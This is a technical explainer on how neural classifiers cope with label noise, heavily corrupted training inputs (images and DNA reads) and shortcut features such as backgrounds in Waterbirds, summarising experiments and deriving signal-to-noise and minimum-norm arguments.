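An annotator who labels every poodle a cat makes few errors overall, but leaves the classifier no correctly labeled poodles to learn from. In one experiment by Drory and colleagues, 20 percent of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were wrong. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent when the errors were spread at random, but fell to about 80 percent when they affected whole groups of similar images.

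To create such groups, they divided each class into clusters of similar images and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. A test image was then usually classified correctly if it resembled the untouched clusters and incorrectly if it resembled the relabeled one. Accuracy therefore fell roughly one percentage point for each additional percent of wrong labels, starting with the first errors, whereas randomly spread errors do little harm until their share approaches a threshold.

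Human labeling errors on ordinary photographs seem to be mostly of the harmless kind. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, which consists of CIFAR-10 images labeled by crowd workers, 40 percent of labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the clean and the noisy labels, and estimate that the most likely label differs between the two sets for at most about 4 percent of images.

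### A hundred random labels for each clean one

The best-known demonstration that networks can learn from overwhelmingly wrong labels is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017). They kept a fixed set of n clean examples and added α noisy ones for each, so the noisy fraction was ρ = α/(1 + α). In the main experiment, they drew the noisy labels uniformly from all classes.

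On MNIST, a four-layer convolutional network reached 91 percent accuracy with 100 noisy labels per clean one (ρ = 0.99). A 101-layer network reached 85 percent on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 10 (ρ = 0.91). On ImageNet, an 18-layer network had the right class among its five highest-scoring guesses 70 percent of the time at a ratio of 5 (ρ = 0.83). Larger networks generally did better. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40 percent on MNIST at a ratio of 100.

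With ten classes and α = 100, each group of 101 examples contains one clean label and, on average, ten noisy labels of each class. The right label therefore appears 11 times in 101, or 10.9 percent of the time, and each wrong label 10 times, or 9.9 percent. The network succeeds because the right label leads each wrong one by one percentage point. If the noisy labels excluded the true class, the right label's share would be 1 percent and each wrong label's 11 percent, and a learner that picks the most common label would be wrong almost every time.

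In other experiments, Rolnick and colleagues tested the rule more directly on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. They gradually made one wrong label more common until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were almost equally common. It made little difference whether that wrong label belonged to a similar-looking digit.

The source of the noisy images mattered more. On CIFAR-10, randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, lowered accuracy only about half as much as randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images. Images of random pixels had no appreciable effect. The plurality rule predicts this, since examples unlike any target input don't change the label frequencies near the target inputs.

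In the main experiments, each image appeared once with its right label and many more times with random labels, so no network could reproduce all the training labels. This might have made memorization less of a problem than in a data set where each image has one label. Rolnick and colleagues checked this using 2,500 clean MNIST images and found essentially the same accuracy when the noisy examples were all different images. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the check could not go beyond 23 noisy examples per clean one.

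### How many clean examples are enough

The right label leads at every ρ below 1 under uniform noise, but in a finite sample, random variation can hide a small lead. Consider a group of inputs that the learner treats alike, with n clean examples and αn noisy ones. The clean examples put the right label n ahead of any particular wrong label. Each noisy example adds one to this lead with probability 1/K, subtracts one with probability 1/K and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so it contributes a variance of 2/K. This gives

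expected lead = n, standard deviation of the lead = √(2αn/K).

For the expected lead to be z standard deviations, the group needs

n = 2z²α/K

clean examples, a number proportional to the noise ratio α. With ten classes and z = 3, the requirement is 18 clean examples per group at α = 10, 90 at α = 50 and 180 at α = 100. A particular wrong label then overtakes the right one with a probability of about 0.1 percent.

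Zhu and colleagues' general bound gives the same proportionality. Under uniform noise, the excess error is at most on the order of √(V(1 + α)/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where V measures the richness of the hypothesis class. They also prove a lower bound that grows with α in the same way, so in the worst case every learner needs proportionally more clean examples unless it has other information, such as a trusted set.

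The measurements of Rolnick and colleagues roughly agree. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 clean examples at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, so α and the number of clean examples both rose fivefold. They describe the growth over the full range of noise levels as slightly faster than linear. If each digit formed a single group, the calculation above would require only 180 and 900 clean examples in total. The network needed about eleven times as many, which is not surprising, because it also had to learn which images belong together from the noisy labels.

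The training procedure may explain why the number of clean examples needed grew slightly faster than linearly. The network adjusts its weights after each batch of 128 examples, and at α = 100 a batch contains only one or two clean examples on average. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made a network more robust, probably because the effects of random labels cancel out better. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by using the expected loss, accuracy did not fall as α rose. They did not test whether batch size accounts for the extra clean examples needed.

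Because the required n grows with α, the total training set, n(1 + α), grows roughly with α². The two MNIST results correspond to training sets of 22,000 examples at ρ = 0.91 and 510,000 at ρ = 0.98. In a training set of fixed size N, the smallest tolerable clean share is therefore roughly proportional to 1/√N. If n is fixed, adding noisy examples reduces the right label's lead, measured in standard deviations, in proportion to 1/√α. Accuracy eventually approaches chance, even though the right label would lead at every ρ below 1 with unlimited clean data.

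### Memorizing wrong labels

These calculations assume that the learner averages over many examples. A large network can instead fit each training label individually, including the wrong ones. In the extreme case, it gives every test input the label of the single closest training example. Under uniform noise, and if that example always belongs to the right class, accuracy is then the share of correct labels:

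accuracy = 1 − ρ + ρ/K.

With ten classes, accuracy is 55 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 19 percent at ρ = 0.9, whereas the plurality rule would give 100 percent at both. Accuracy falls linearly with ρ instead of dropping suddenly, and the breakdown point at the 60 percent level falls from 1 to 0.44. Real networks usually fall between these two cases.

Networks tend to memorize wrong labels late in training. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of the labels flipped at random. At first, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled training images, but with further training it reproduced their wrong labels.

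In *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021) study a two-class case that helps explain why a network learns the true labels before it fits the wrong ones. The classes are coded as +1 and −1, and noisy labels are equally likely to be either, so they average zero. During the first pass through the data, every example is new to the network, so on average the noisy examples only pull its output towards zero. If ρ is the share of examples with noisy labels, the best output is 1 − ρ times the true label, which still has the right sign. On later passes, the network sees the same wrong labels again and can fit them one by one.

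Early stopping ends training before the network fits the wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves that, under its assumptions, a large network whose weights are still close to their starting values fits the correct labels but not the wrong ones, even when a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. The weights have to move much farther to fit the wrong labels. Early stopping therefore helps the network learn the most common label for each kind of input, but it can't correct the network when that label is wrong.

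It also requires a way to tell when to stop. Under uniform noise, noisy validation labels can help, because a classifier's agreement with them rises with its true accuracy. At high ρ, though, it rises only slightly. At ρ = 0.99 with ten classes, a classifier with 90 percent true accuracy agrees with 10.8 percent of noisy labels, and one with 50 percent true accuracy agrees with 10.4 percent. Reliably telling the two apart takes roughly 20,000 noisy validation examples, or a much smaller trusted set.

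Researchers still disagree about whether large networks need early stopping. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 cars with random ones. Smaller networks became worse with prolonged training, while larger and deeper ones performed best after memorizing all the training data. The paper proposes that large, competitive image classifiers do not benefit from early stopping even under extensive label noise, although existing theory for shallow networks suggests the opposite. However, its example is fairly mild, because only 20 percent of the labels were random and all of those were on cars, so the labels near cats and dogs stayed clean.

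Another way to limit memorization is to learn the features without the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues took features from networks trained on other data or without labels, and fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. As noise increased, the linear classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, while the accuracy of a 50-layer network trained entirely on the noisy labels declined. Using features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, the linear classifier reached 95.7 percent accuracy when trained on the noisiest human labels in CIFAR-10N.

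### Extreme label noise in 2026

Methods designed for noisy labels now do well on CIFAR-10 at noise rates up to about 95 percent. Many build on DivideMix, which trains two networks and treats examples with a low loss as correctly labeled. It discards the labels of the other examples but keeps their images, which the networks then label themselves. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also compares each image with its nearest neighbors in DINOv2's feature space. If an image has the same label as a neighbor already judged to be correctly labeled, XMix keeps that label too.

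| | CIFAR-10, 92% noise | CIFAR-10, 95% | CIFAR-10, 98% | CIFAR-100, 92% | CIFAR-100, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels still correct | 17.2% | 14.5% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy of DivideMix | 57.6% | 51.3% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy of UNICON, another earlier method | 87.6% | 80.8% | 50.6% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Accuracy of XMix | 93.9% | 92.7% | 56.5% | 64.1% | 31.4% |

The first row assumes that replacement labels are drawn from all classes, including the right one. *XMix* describes noisy labels as switching to another class, but its equations imply that they are drawn uniformly from all classes. If the draws excluded the right class, the right label would be the rarest in all three CIFAR-10 columns, and accuracy above 90 percent would be hard to explain.

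The method can work without isolating the clean examples. At 95 percent noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 92.7 percent accuracy even though only 26 percent of the labels it selected were correct. Part of the improvement over older methods comes from DINOv2, which was trained on many images outside CIFAR. In a version built on DivideMix and tested at 90 percent noise, replacing DINOv2's features with weaker ones lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 87.2 percent, still well above the 76 percent that DivideMix reached alone.

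Unlike some recent methods, *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) needs a small set of correctly labeled examples. It uses them to estimate separately how much to trust each training example's given label and the network's own prediction, so that training can largely ignore an example when neither is useful.

The low accuracy at 98 percent noise seems to be mainly a failure of learning rather than a lack of information in the labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each class has about 100 clean labels and 4,900 random ones. If a learner could group the images perfectly by class, the right label would appear on average 100 more times than any particular wrong one, a lead of 3.2 standard deviations. Choosing the most common label in each group would then nearly always give the right class. In CIFAR-100 at 95 percent noise, the lead would be about eight standard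 deviations, but the best accuracy in the table is 31.4 percent. The difficulty is in forming the groups, since counting labels works only if images of the same class are already together.

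## When the training inputs carry almost no signal

A correct label teaches a classifier little if the input is mostly noise. In the main experiments on images and DNA described below, researchers degraded every training input to some corruption level p but kept the labels correct. Here p measures the severity of the shift, not the fraction of shifted examples, ρ, which is always 1. As p approaches one, the question becomes the same as for a wholly shifted training set, namely how much a classifier can still learn about a target distribution when its training data contain almost no information about it.

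### Learning from unrecognizable images

*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* used two kinds of corruption. *Replacement noise* swaps each pixel for a random gray value with probability p, independently of the other pixels. *Additive noise* blends every pixel with random noise, giving the pixel's own value a weight of 1 − p and the noise a weight of p. In both cases, the image is intact at p = 0 and pure noise at p = 1.

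The main experiment applied replacement noise to about 54,000 training images from each of three ten-class datasets: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). The test images were intact. The networks were small, with three fully connected hidden layers of 128 units. At p = 0.8, accuracy was still about 70 percent or higher on all three datasets, and it fell to chance (10 percent) only as p approached one. Each image kept the same noise in all 20 passes through the data, so the networks could not recover the image by averaging several noisy copies.

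Around p = 0.9, the networks were about as accurate as a much simpler classifier, the *class-average rule*, which averages the intact training images of each class and assigns a test image to the class whose average it most resembles. The paper shows that at high p the networks in fact compute a close approximation of this rule.

### Why only class averages survive

Suppose a class has 1,000 training images and p is 0.99. A given pixel keeps its true value in about 10 of these images, which is enough for a rough estimate of its average. A given pair of pixels keeps both true values in the same image with probability 0.0001, or in 0.1 images on average. The training set therefore contains almost no information about relations between pixels, such as those that form the edge of a stroke.

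The formal derivation relies on a property of very wide networks. Training changes each of their weights so little that the output is almost a linear function of the changes. What the network learns from one input then carries over to another according to a fixed measure of similarity, the *neural tangent kernel*. Its value for two inputs is high if the weight changes that raise the output on one also raise it on the other. In the limit of infinite width, training with squared error gives the same result as a regression with this kernel:

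score of class i = kᵀ K⁻¹ yᵢ.

Here k holds the kernel values between the test image and each training image, K holds those between pairs of training images, and yᵢ is 1 for training images of class i and 0 for the others. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

The paper rescales each image so that its pixel values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, and uses noise with the same mean and variance. The kernel then depends on the *overlap* between two images, which is the product of their values at each pixel, averaged over all d pixels. Replacement noise reduces the expected overlap between an intact test image and a training image to 1 − p times its original value, since that share of the pixels survives. Between two training images, the factor is (1 − p)², because a pixel contributes only if it survives in both. At p = 0.97, the first factor is 3 percent and the second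 is 0.09 percent.

So K contains almost no information about which training images are alike. Its diagonal entries are all about equal, and so are its other entries, which means that K⁻¹ treats every training image in the same way. Only k still distinguishes the classes. The score of class i comes down to the sum of the test image's overlaps with the training images of that class, compared with the average of such sums over all classes. Summing the overlaps with N/C images is the same as taking the overlap with their average and multiplying by N/C, so

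score of class i ≈ constant + B(1 − p)(N/C) × overlap(test image, average of class i − average of all images) + A√(N/(Cd)) × ξᵢ,

where N is the number of training images, C the number of classes and ξᵢ a random error with a variance of 1. The averages in this formula are those of the intact images, although the network never saw one. The last term arises because each overlap with a noisy image has a random error of order 1/√d, and N/C such errors add up to one that is √(N/C) times as large.

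Adding layers or changing the activation function affects only the constants A and B. When the inputs are pure noise, the training images are interchangeable, so near p = 1 each layer multiplies the small remaining differences by the same factor for every image.

### The signal-to-noise law

The term with B is the signal and the term with A is the noise. Squaring their ratio gives

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ (1 − p)² d N/C.

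If the surviving signal 1 − p is halved, for example when p rises from 0.9 to 0.95, offsetting the loss takes four times as much data. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a hundred times as much. Uniform label noise follows a similar law, in which the smallest tolerable share of clean examples in a training set of fixed size N is roughly proportional to 1/√N. In both cases, the signal grows in proportion to the number of examples, while random errors grow only with the square root of that number.

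A simplified model in the same paper shows what the law means for accuracy. The scores of all ten classes vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the right class has a higher average score than the others. Its average lead is proportional to 1 − p. Evaluating the model's formula gives:

| Average lead of the right class, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 34% |
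| 1.5 | 51% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 90% |

If accuracy is 90 percent at some p, halving the surviving signal lowers accuracy to 51 percent, and halving the signal again lowers it to about 27 percent. The decline is smooth, but it can look like a sudden drop on a graph of accuracy against p. With four times as much data, the whole decline happens within half the distance from p = 1. With unlimited data, accuracy at every p below 1 would stay at the level that class averages can support, then drop to chance at exactly p = 1.

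The model also explains why accuracy varied most between repeated runs at intermediate values of p, and less at p = 1. Whether the network classifies an image correctly is least predictable when its probability of doing so is one half. A single run therefore gives a poor estimate of the value of p at which accuracy reaches 50 percent.

The paper tests how the ratio depends on N and d using networks trained on 1,000 to 4,000 MNIST images at p = 0.97, with image sizes from 28 × 28 to 64 × 64 pixels. If the ratio is proportional to Nd, a log-log plot of the ratio against Nd should have a slope of 1. The fitted slope was 1.03. Enlarging the images added no detail, but each new pixel received independent noise, so the largest images gave the network about five times as many noisy readings of the same picture. Higher resolution would help less in a camera whose neighboring pixels share the same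 noise.

By this law, 54,000 training images at p = 0.992 should give the same signal-to-noise ratio as 4,000 images at p = 0.97. This is an extrapolation, because the paper derives the law only for moderate N and the experiment did not vary p.

### How far the theory reaches

Separate evidence supports the dependence on p. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* fitted three constants to the outputs of networks trained at p = 0.97 and used them to predict accuracy at other values of p. The predictions matched the accuracy of networks with 2,048-unit layers when p was about 0.9 or higher. Results were similar with additive noise, and with a deeper network that used a different activation function. As p fell below about 0.9, the networks' accuracy increasingly exceeded the predictions, presumably because enough pairs of pixels survive for the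 networks to learn more than averages.

High accuracy also requires that the class averages differ. They do on the three image sets. For example, the average 0 has a dark hole where the average 1 has a stroke. But suppose one class consists of circles and another of squares, and half the images in each class are photographic negatives. Both classes then average to a uniform gray, and the class-average rule can't tell them apart at any p. The classes would still differ in how pairs of pixels correlate, but this signal shrinks as (1 − p)². By a rough calculation similar to the one above, if 1 − p halved, it would take sixteen times as much data to compensate. A network trained on such images should fail at a much lower p than one trained on digits.

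If a classifier will face noisy images in use, intact training images come from the wrong distribution. In tests on MNIST with different corruption levels in training and testing, the best training level was close to the test level. For a classifier that might face any test level from 0 to 1, training at about p = 0.65 gave the best accuracy averaged over all levels. At every training level, though, the networks did best on intact test images. The class-average rule predicts this, because a test image without noise overlaps most reliably with the averages.

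### DNA classifiers that all fail at the same point

Karr and Ruane found that classifiers of DNA failed much earlier and more abruptly. The classifiers had to identify which of three viruses a 101-base read came from, using the frequencies of the 64 possible base triplets. Besides the neural network mentioned earlier, they trained a Bayes classifier, a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees. When trained on intact reads, the four classified about 75 to 86 percent of 6,000 test reads correctly.

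They then changed each base in the training reads to a different one with probability p, left the test reads unchanged, and retrained all four classifiers. Accuracy declined linearly, at about the same rate for every classifier, until p reached about 0.75, and then dropped steeply. From that point on, the classifiers assigned almost every read to the adenovirus. A third of the test reads came from the adenovirus, so accuracy settled near chance.

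Karr and Ruane call the sudden drop unforeseen. Repeating the experiment gave nearly identical results, and the drop came at the same place with reads of 200 bases. They suggest that 0.75 may be the mean of a random variable that depends on which bases change, and that the number is specific to this setting.

### Why three quarters?

A simpler explanation, which Karr and Ruane do not consider, is that at 0.75 the degraded bases contain no information about the original ones. If a changed base is equally likely to become any of the other three, each base keeps its original value with probability 1 − p and takes each other value with probability p/3. At p = 3/4, all four values have probability 1/4 whatever the original was. This is the same (k − 1)/k threshold as for wrong labels spread evenly over the wrong classes, with k = 4 because DNA has four bases.

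The assumption also implies that any difference between two genomes in how often a base occurs shrinks by the factor

1 − 4p/3,

which is 1 for intact reads, 1/3 at p = 0.5, zero at p = 0.75 and −0.2 at p = 0.9. Beyond 0.75 the signal returns with its sign reversed, so that a genome unusually rich in one base produces training reads that are unusually poor in it.

The pixel experiments had no such threshold because each replaced pixel received a value drawn independently of the original. For DNA, the equivalent would be to redraw each base with probability q, choosing from all four bases, including the original. This changes a base with probability 3q/4, so p = 0.75 corresponds to q = 1. On this scale, the DNA classifiers fail at the same point as the image networks, when nearly all of the input is noise.

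The factor can also explain why the drop is so steep. Each virus contributed nearly 2,000 reads, or about 200,000 bases. Suppose that a base is 10 percentage points more common in one virus than in another. At p = 0.70 the difference is only 0.7 points, but with this many bases that is still about five times the standard error. At p = 0.75 the difference is zero. Karr and Ruane varied p in steps of 0.05 in this range, so a clearly detectable signal could disappear in a single step.

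The pattern of agreement among the four classifiers is further evidence for the reversal. They mostly agreed below 0.75, behaved erratically around it, and agreed again above it, where they all chose the adenovirus. A reversed signal would explain why they all made the same mistake, but there is no obvious reason this would happen if the training reads above 0.75 were pure noise.

It might even explain the choice of the adenovirus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bases G and C make up 38 percent of one genome, 41 percent of another and 46 percent of a third. At p = 0.9, their shares in the training reads become 52.4, 51.8 and 50.8 percent. Intact test reads from all three genomes usually have lower shares than any of these, so they are closest to the third. A classifier that used only this share would assign nearly every read to the genome with the most even mix of bases. Comparing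 the base composition of the three viruses would show whether that genome is the adenovirus's. By the same reasoning, however, most reads would go to the genome with the least even mix when p is just below 0.75. Karr and Ruane describe classifiers that are still generally correct there, so the triplet frequencies must contain information that this share does not.

The explanation depends on how the simulation software chooses a new base. Karr and Ruane say only that it changes a base "to another value", which need not mean that the other three are equally likely. But an even choice predicts a single sharp failure at 0.75, and an uneven choice would probably have produced a different pattern. If two thirds of the changes swapped A with G or C with T, for example, A would become indistinguishable from G at p = 0.6, but A and G would remain distinguishable from C and T at every p.

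Karr and Ruane also started from already degraded training reads to see whether the failure would come earlier. It still came at 0.75, and they conclude that classifiers treat whatever training data they get as the truth. The factor 1 − 4p/3 gives the same point without any assumption about classifiers. Two rounds of changes with probabilities p₁ and p₂ multiply the signal by (1 − 4p₁/3)(1 − 4p₂/3), which is zero at p₂ = 0.75 for every p₁.

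The reversed signal can explain the results for reads degraded at 0.5 beforehand, but not for those degraded at 0.9. In the first experiment, training at 0.9 already led to almost nothing but adenovirus predictions, so the classifiers in the 0.9 run should have failed from the start. Yet Karr and Ruane describe the results as very similar to those of the first experiment, with the breakdown again at 0.75, which doesn't fit their earlier finding.

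### When only some reads are degraded

In another experiment, they varied p together with the shifted fraction by degrading only a random share ρ of the training reads. Both ρ and p ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. They measured how many test reads three of the classifiers agreed on. Agreement broke down only when both ρ and p reached 0.75, and fell little when one was high and the other low.

If the signal in the intact reads and the signal in the degraded ones simply average out, the factor becomes

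(1 − ρ) + ρ(1 − 4p/3) = 1 − 4ρp/3,

which is zero when ρp = 3/4. At p = 0.95 that requires ρ = 0.79, and at p = 0.85 it requires ρ = 0.88. Since neither probability can exceed 1, both must be above 0.75, which puts the failure in the corner where Karr and Ruane found it. They had tried to predict agreement from the smaller of the two probabilities. This worked fairly well overall, but predicted far too much agreement once both were above 0.75. The product ρp might do better.

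With ρ = 0.79 and p = 0.95, about a fifth of the reads are still intact. The reversed signal in the other reads cancels their signal in the average, but each intact read still carries it. A more capable learner that could identify the intact reads would have about 1,200 good training examples.

Degrading the reads of only some viruses had a different effect. When Karr and Ruane left one virus's training reads intact and degraded those of the other two, the classifiers gradually assigned more test reads to the intact virus, whichever it was, with at most a mild break at 0.75. The test reads were all intact, so they resembled the intact training reads more than the degraded ones, regardless of which virus they came from. When only one virus's training reads were degraded, the classifiers assigned its test reads to the other two. Damaged inputs can therefore bias a classifier well before the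 signal disappears, even with correct labels, if some classes are damaged more than others.

### Input noise compared with altered class proportions

In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of noisy inputs and a change in class proportions under otherwise identical conditions. They used images from a generator trained on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. For each condition, they trained a 50-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet, on 5,000 images and tested it on 2,000 images with no noise and the original class proportions. The noise was Gaussian, and pixel values ranged from −1 to 1.

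| Training images | Accuracy on unshifted test images |
|---|---|
| Equal classes, no noise | 97.7% |
| Classes in proportions of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 97.5% |
| Classes in proportions of 70, 20 and 10 percent | 97.4% |
| Equal classes, noise with standard deviation 0.05 | 97.6% |
| Equal classes, noise with standard deviation 0.10 | 95.7% |
| Equal classes, noise with standard deviation 0.15 | 76.9% |
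| Proportions of 70, 20 and 10 percent, noise of 0.10 | 95.7% |

Strong noise reduced accuracy by about 21 percentage points, whereas the most uneven class proportions reduced it by 0.3 and caused no further drop when combined with moderate noise. The figure for the strongest noise is uncertain because it averages only three runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the kind of shift matters far more than its size. They measure size by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and say that noise did much more harm than class imbalance at a comparable divergence. But the divergence they report depends only on the class proportions, so by that measure the noisy training sets with equally sized classes are no more shifted than the baseline. The experiment therefore does not compare noise and imbalance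 of equal size, though it does show that fairly weak noise can do much more damage than moderate imbalance.

Their results suggest that this damage arose because the networks learned rules that worked on noisy images and did not carry over to images without noise. Their own explanation is that the noise destroyed the features that classifiers rely on, but the same networks were 98 percent accurate on held-out images with the same noise as the training images, even at the strongest level. The noisy images therefore still contained nearly all the information needed to tell the animals apart. When p is close to one, by contrast, the training images contain little to learn from, and no learner could do well without more of them.

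By contrast, the fully connected networks trained on MNIST did better on intact test images than on noisy ones. Comparing images with class averages works at least as well without noise. A large pretrained network can use much finer detail, some of which may exist only when noise is present. The robustness of small networks to extreme noise is therefore weak evidence that larger ones will tolerate a mild mismatch.

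The class imbalance that Khorasani and colleagues tested was also mild, since the rarest class still had about 500 images. Karr and Ruane tested a much larger one by adding correctly labeled reads from other organisms, nearly all from one bacterium, to the training data for the three viruses. When the bacterium's reads outnumbered those of each virus by about 12 to 1, the random forest assigned two thirds of the 6,000 virus reads in the test set to the bacterium. At about 70 to 1, it assigned all but one of them to the bacterium.

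## When a shortcut fits nearly every training example

A classifier can fail even when every training image is clear and correctly labeled, because an unintended feature may predict the labels almost as well as the intended one. A standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The classifier should use the bird (the *core feature*), but it can get most of the labels right from the background (the *shortcut feature*).

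The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two sources of such correlations. Some exist in the world, as with birds and their habitats. Others come from how people collected the data, for example if most of the waterbird pictures carry one photographer's signature.

Suppose the target distribution shows each kind of bird equally often in front of each background, and the background always matches the bird in the shifted distribution. Half of the clean examples belong to the minority group, and none of the shifted ones do. The minority group's share of the training set is therefore (1 − ρ)/2 on average, and the majority group's share is (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.98, a classifier that uses only the background is wrong on 1 percent of the training images and 50 percent of the target images.

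If a learner could choose only between a rule that identifies every bird correctly and a rule that relies on the background, a single minority example would eliminate the background rule. Accuracy can still collapse when ρ is below 1, because real birds can be hard to recognize and a network can fit the minority images without learning what a waterbird looks like.

### No minority examples at all

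At ρ = 1, the training data do not show whether the bird or the background matters. If one person wants to classify birds and another wants to classify backgrounds, they collect the same training set, and a learning algorithm gives them the same classifier. The two tasks have opposite answers for a waterbird in front of land, so any prediction is right for one task and wrong for the other. On such conflicting images, the classifier's accuracies on the two tasks therefore add up to 100 percent, no matter how much more data of the same kind is used to train it.

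Target accuracy need not collapse at ρ = 1, since an algorithm may happen to rely on the bird, for instance because of earlier training on other images. But that tendency comes from the algorithm, not the data. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) describes a related finding by D'Amour and colleagues that many models can fit a training distribution about equally well yet perform differently in the real world, and that which of them training produces is more or less random.

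The same ambiguity can arise in a tiny part of a training set. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few images of one class in data sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. For one pattern of random pixels, one to three altered images were enough for networks to associate the pattern with that class. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary test images but dropped significantly on test images that carried the pattern. The pattern never appeared with any other class, so the training data contained no counterexample.

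### When the bird is hard to recognize

Even when ρ is below 1, the best classifier for the training distribution may rely heavily on the background. Suppose the background is always unambiguous, and the visible evidence about the bird is a single number x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only x has an error rate of 16 percent on every group.

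On the training distribution, the classifier with the fewest mistakes adds up the evidence from both features. The bird contributes 2x to the log-odds of "waterbird". The background contributes ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), with a plus sign for water and a minus sign for land. In the minority group the two tend to point in opposite directions, which gives

minority error = Φ(½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) − 1).

| Shifted fraction ρ | Majority share | Minority error | Average target error |
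|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 54% | 28% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.998 | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

The decline is gradual, and more training data with the same ρ does not prevent it. Relying on the background is the right choice for the training distribution, and the only reason to do otherwise is knowing that the target distribution differs.

Neural networks can rely on a shortcut more than its reliability justifies. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it). In one experiment, the bird's predictivity stayed at 0.99 while the background's varied. The trained model was more sensitive to the background than the best possible classifier would be, which suggests that the background was more available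 than the bird.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain how a model can fit every minority example and still rely on the shortcut. A model is *overparameterized* if it has many more parameters than it needs to fit all the training data. In their toy model, y is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a is 1 for water and −1 for land. Each input consists of

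- a core feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ_core²,
- a shortcut feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean a and variance σ_spu²,
- N noise features, each with mean 0 and variance σ_noise²/N.

The noise features contain no information about the label, but they let a classifier memorize individual training examples. When N is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A linear classifier can then add weight along one example's noise vector, which changes its score for that example and almost no other input.

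Many weight vectors w now classify the whole training set correctly. Logistic regression without regularization converges, up to scale, to the *minimum-norm* solution:

minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Counting minority examples more heavily in the loss does not change this solution, because the constraints stay the same.

The minimum-norm solution avoids memorization because memorization requires large weights. If the core and shortcut features give an example a score of m < 1 in the direction of its label, the noise features have to supply the remaining 1 − m, which adds about (1 − m)²/σ_noise² to ‖w‖². With a weight of 1 on a noiseless background, every majority example scores 1, while every minority example scores −1 and adds 4/σ_noise². ‖w‖² is then about 1 + 4n_min/σ_noise², where n_min is the number of minority examples. A classifier that uses only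 the bird has to memorize the unclear birds in both groups, so its ‖w‖² grows with the size of the whole training set. If the minority group is small enough, using the background gives a smaller norm.

The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues makes this precise. With n_maj majority examples, it assumes that

- the majority share is at least 1 − 1/2001, or about 99.95 percent,
- σ_core² ≥ 1,
- σ_spu² ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)),
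- σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600²,
- n_min ≥ 100.

For every large enough N, the minimum-norm classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. The comparison in the theorem is a small model with no noise features (N = 0), trained with a loss that gives every group the same total weight. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 when the majority share is exactly 1 − 1/2001, σ_core² = 1, σ_spu² = 0 and the data are unlimited.

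The theorem guarantees failure only if the majority share ρ is at least 0.999, but failure sets in gradually at much lower shares. Solving the minimization numerically for σ_core² = 1, a noiseless background, many examples and unlimited N gives a minority error of about 28 percent at a majority share of 70 percent, 58 percent at 90 percent and nearly 100 percent at 99 percent.

These errors are also close to or somewhat higher than those in the table above, although the classifier there memorizes nothing. The small model in the theorem does well only because its loss is reweighted. With an ordinary loss, its minority error would be 99.7 percent at a majority share of 1 − 1/2001. The theorem shows that reweighting can work for a small model and not for a large one. It does not show that small models are safe under ordinary training, and Sagawa and colleagues found in their experiments that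 they are not.

In their main experiments, Sagawa and colleagues compared models of different sizes, all trained with the reweighted loss. For Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. For CelebA, a collection of portraits in which hair color correlates with gender, they varied the width of a ten-layer network. They also generated 3,000 synthetic examples, 90 percent of them in the majority.

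| Data | Worst-group error of the best small model | Worst-group error of large models |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

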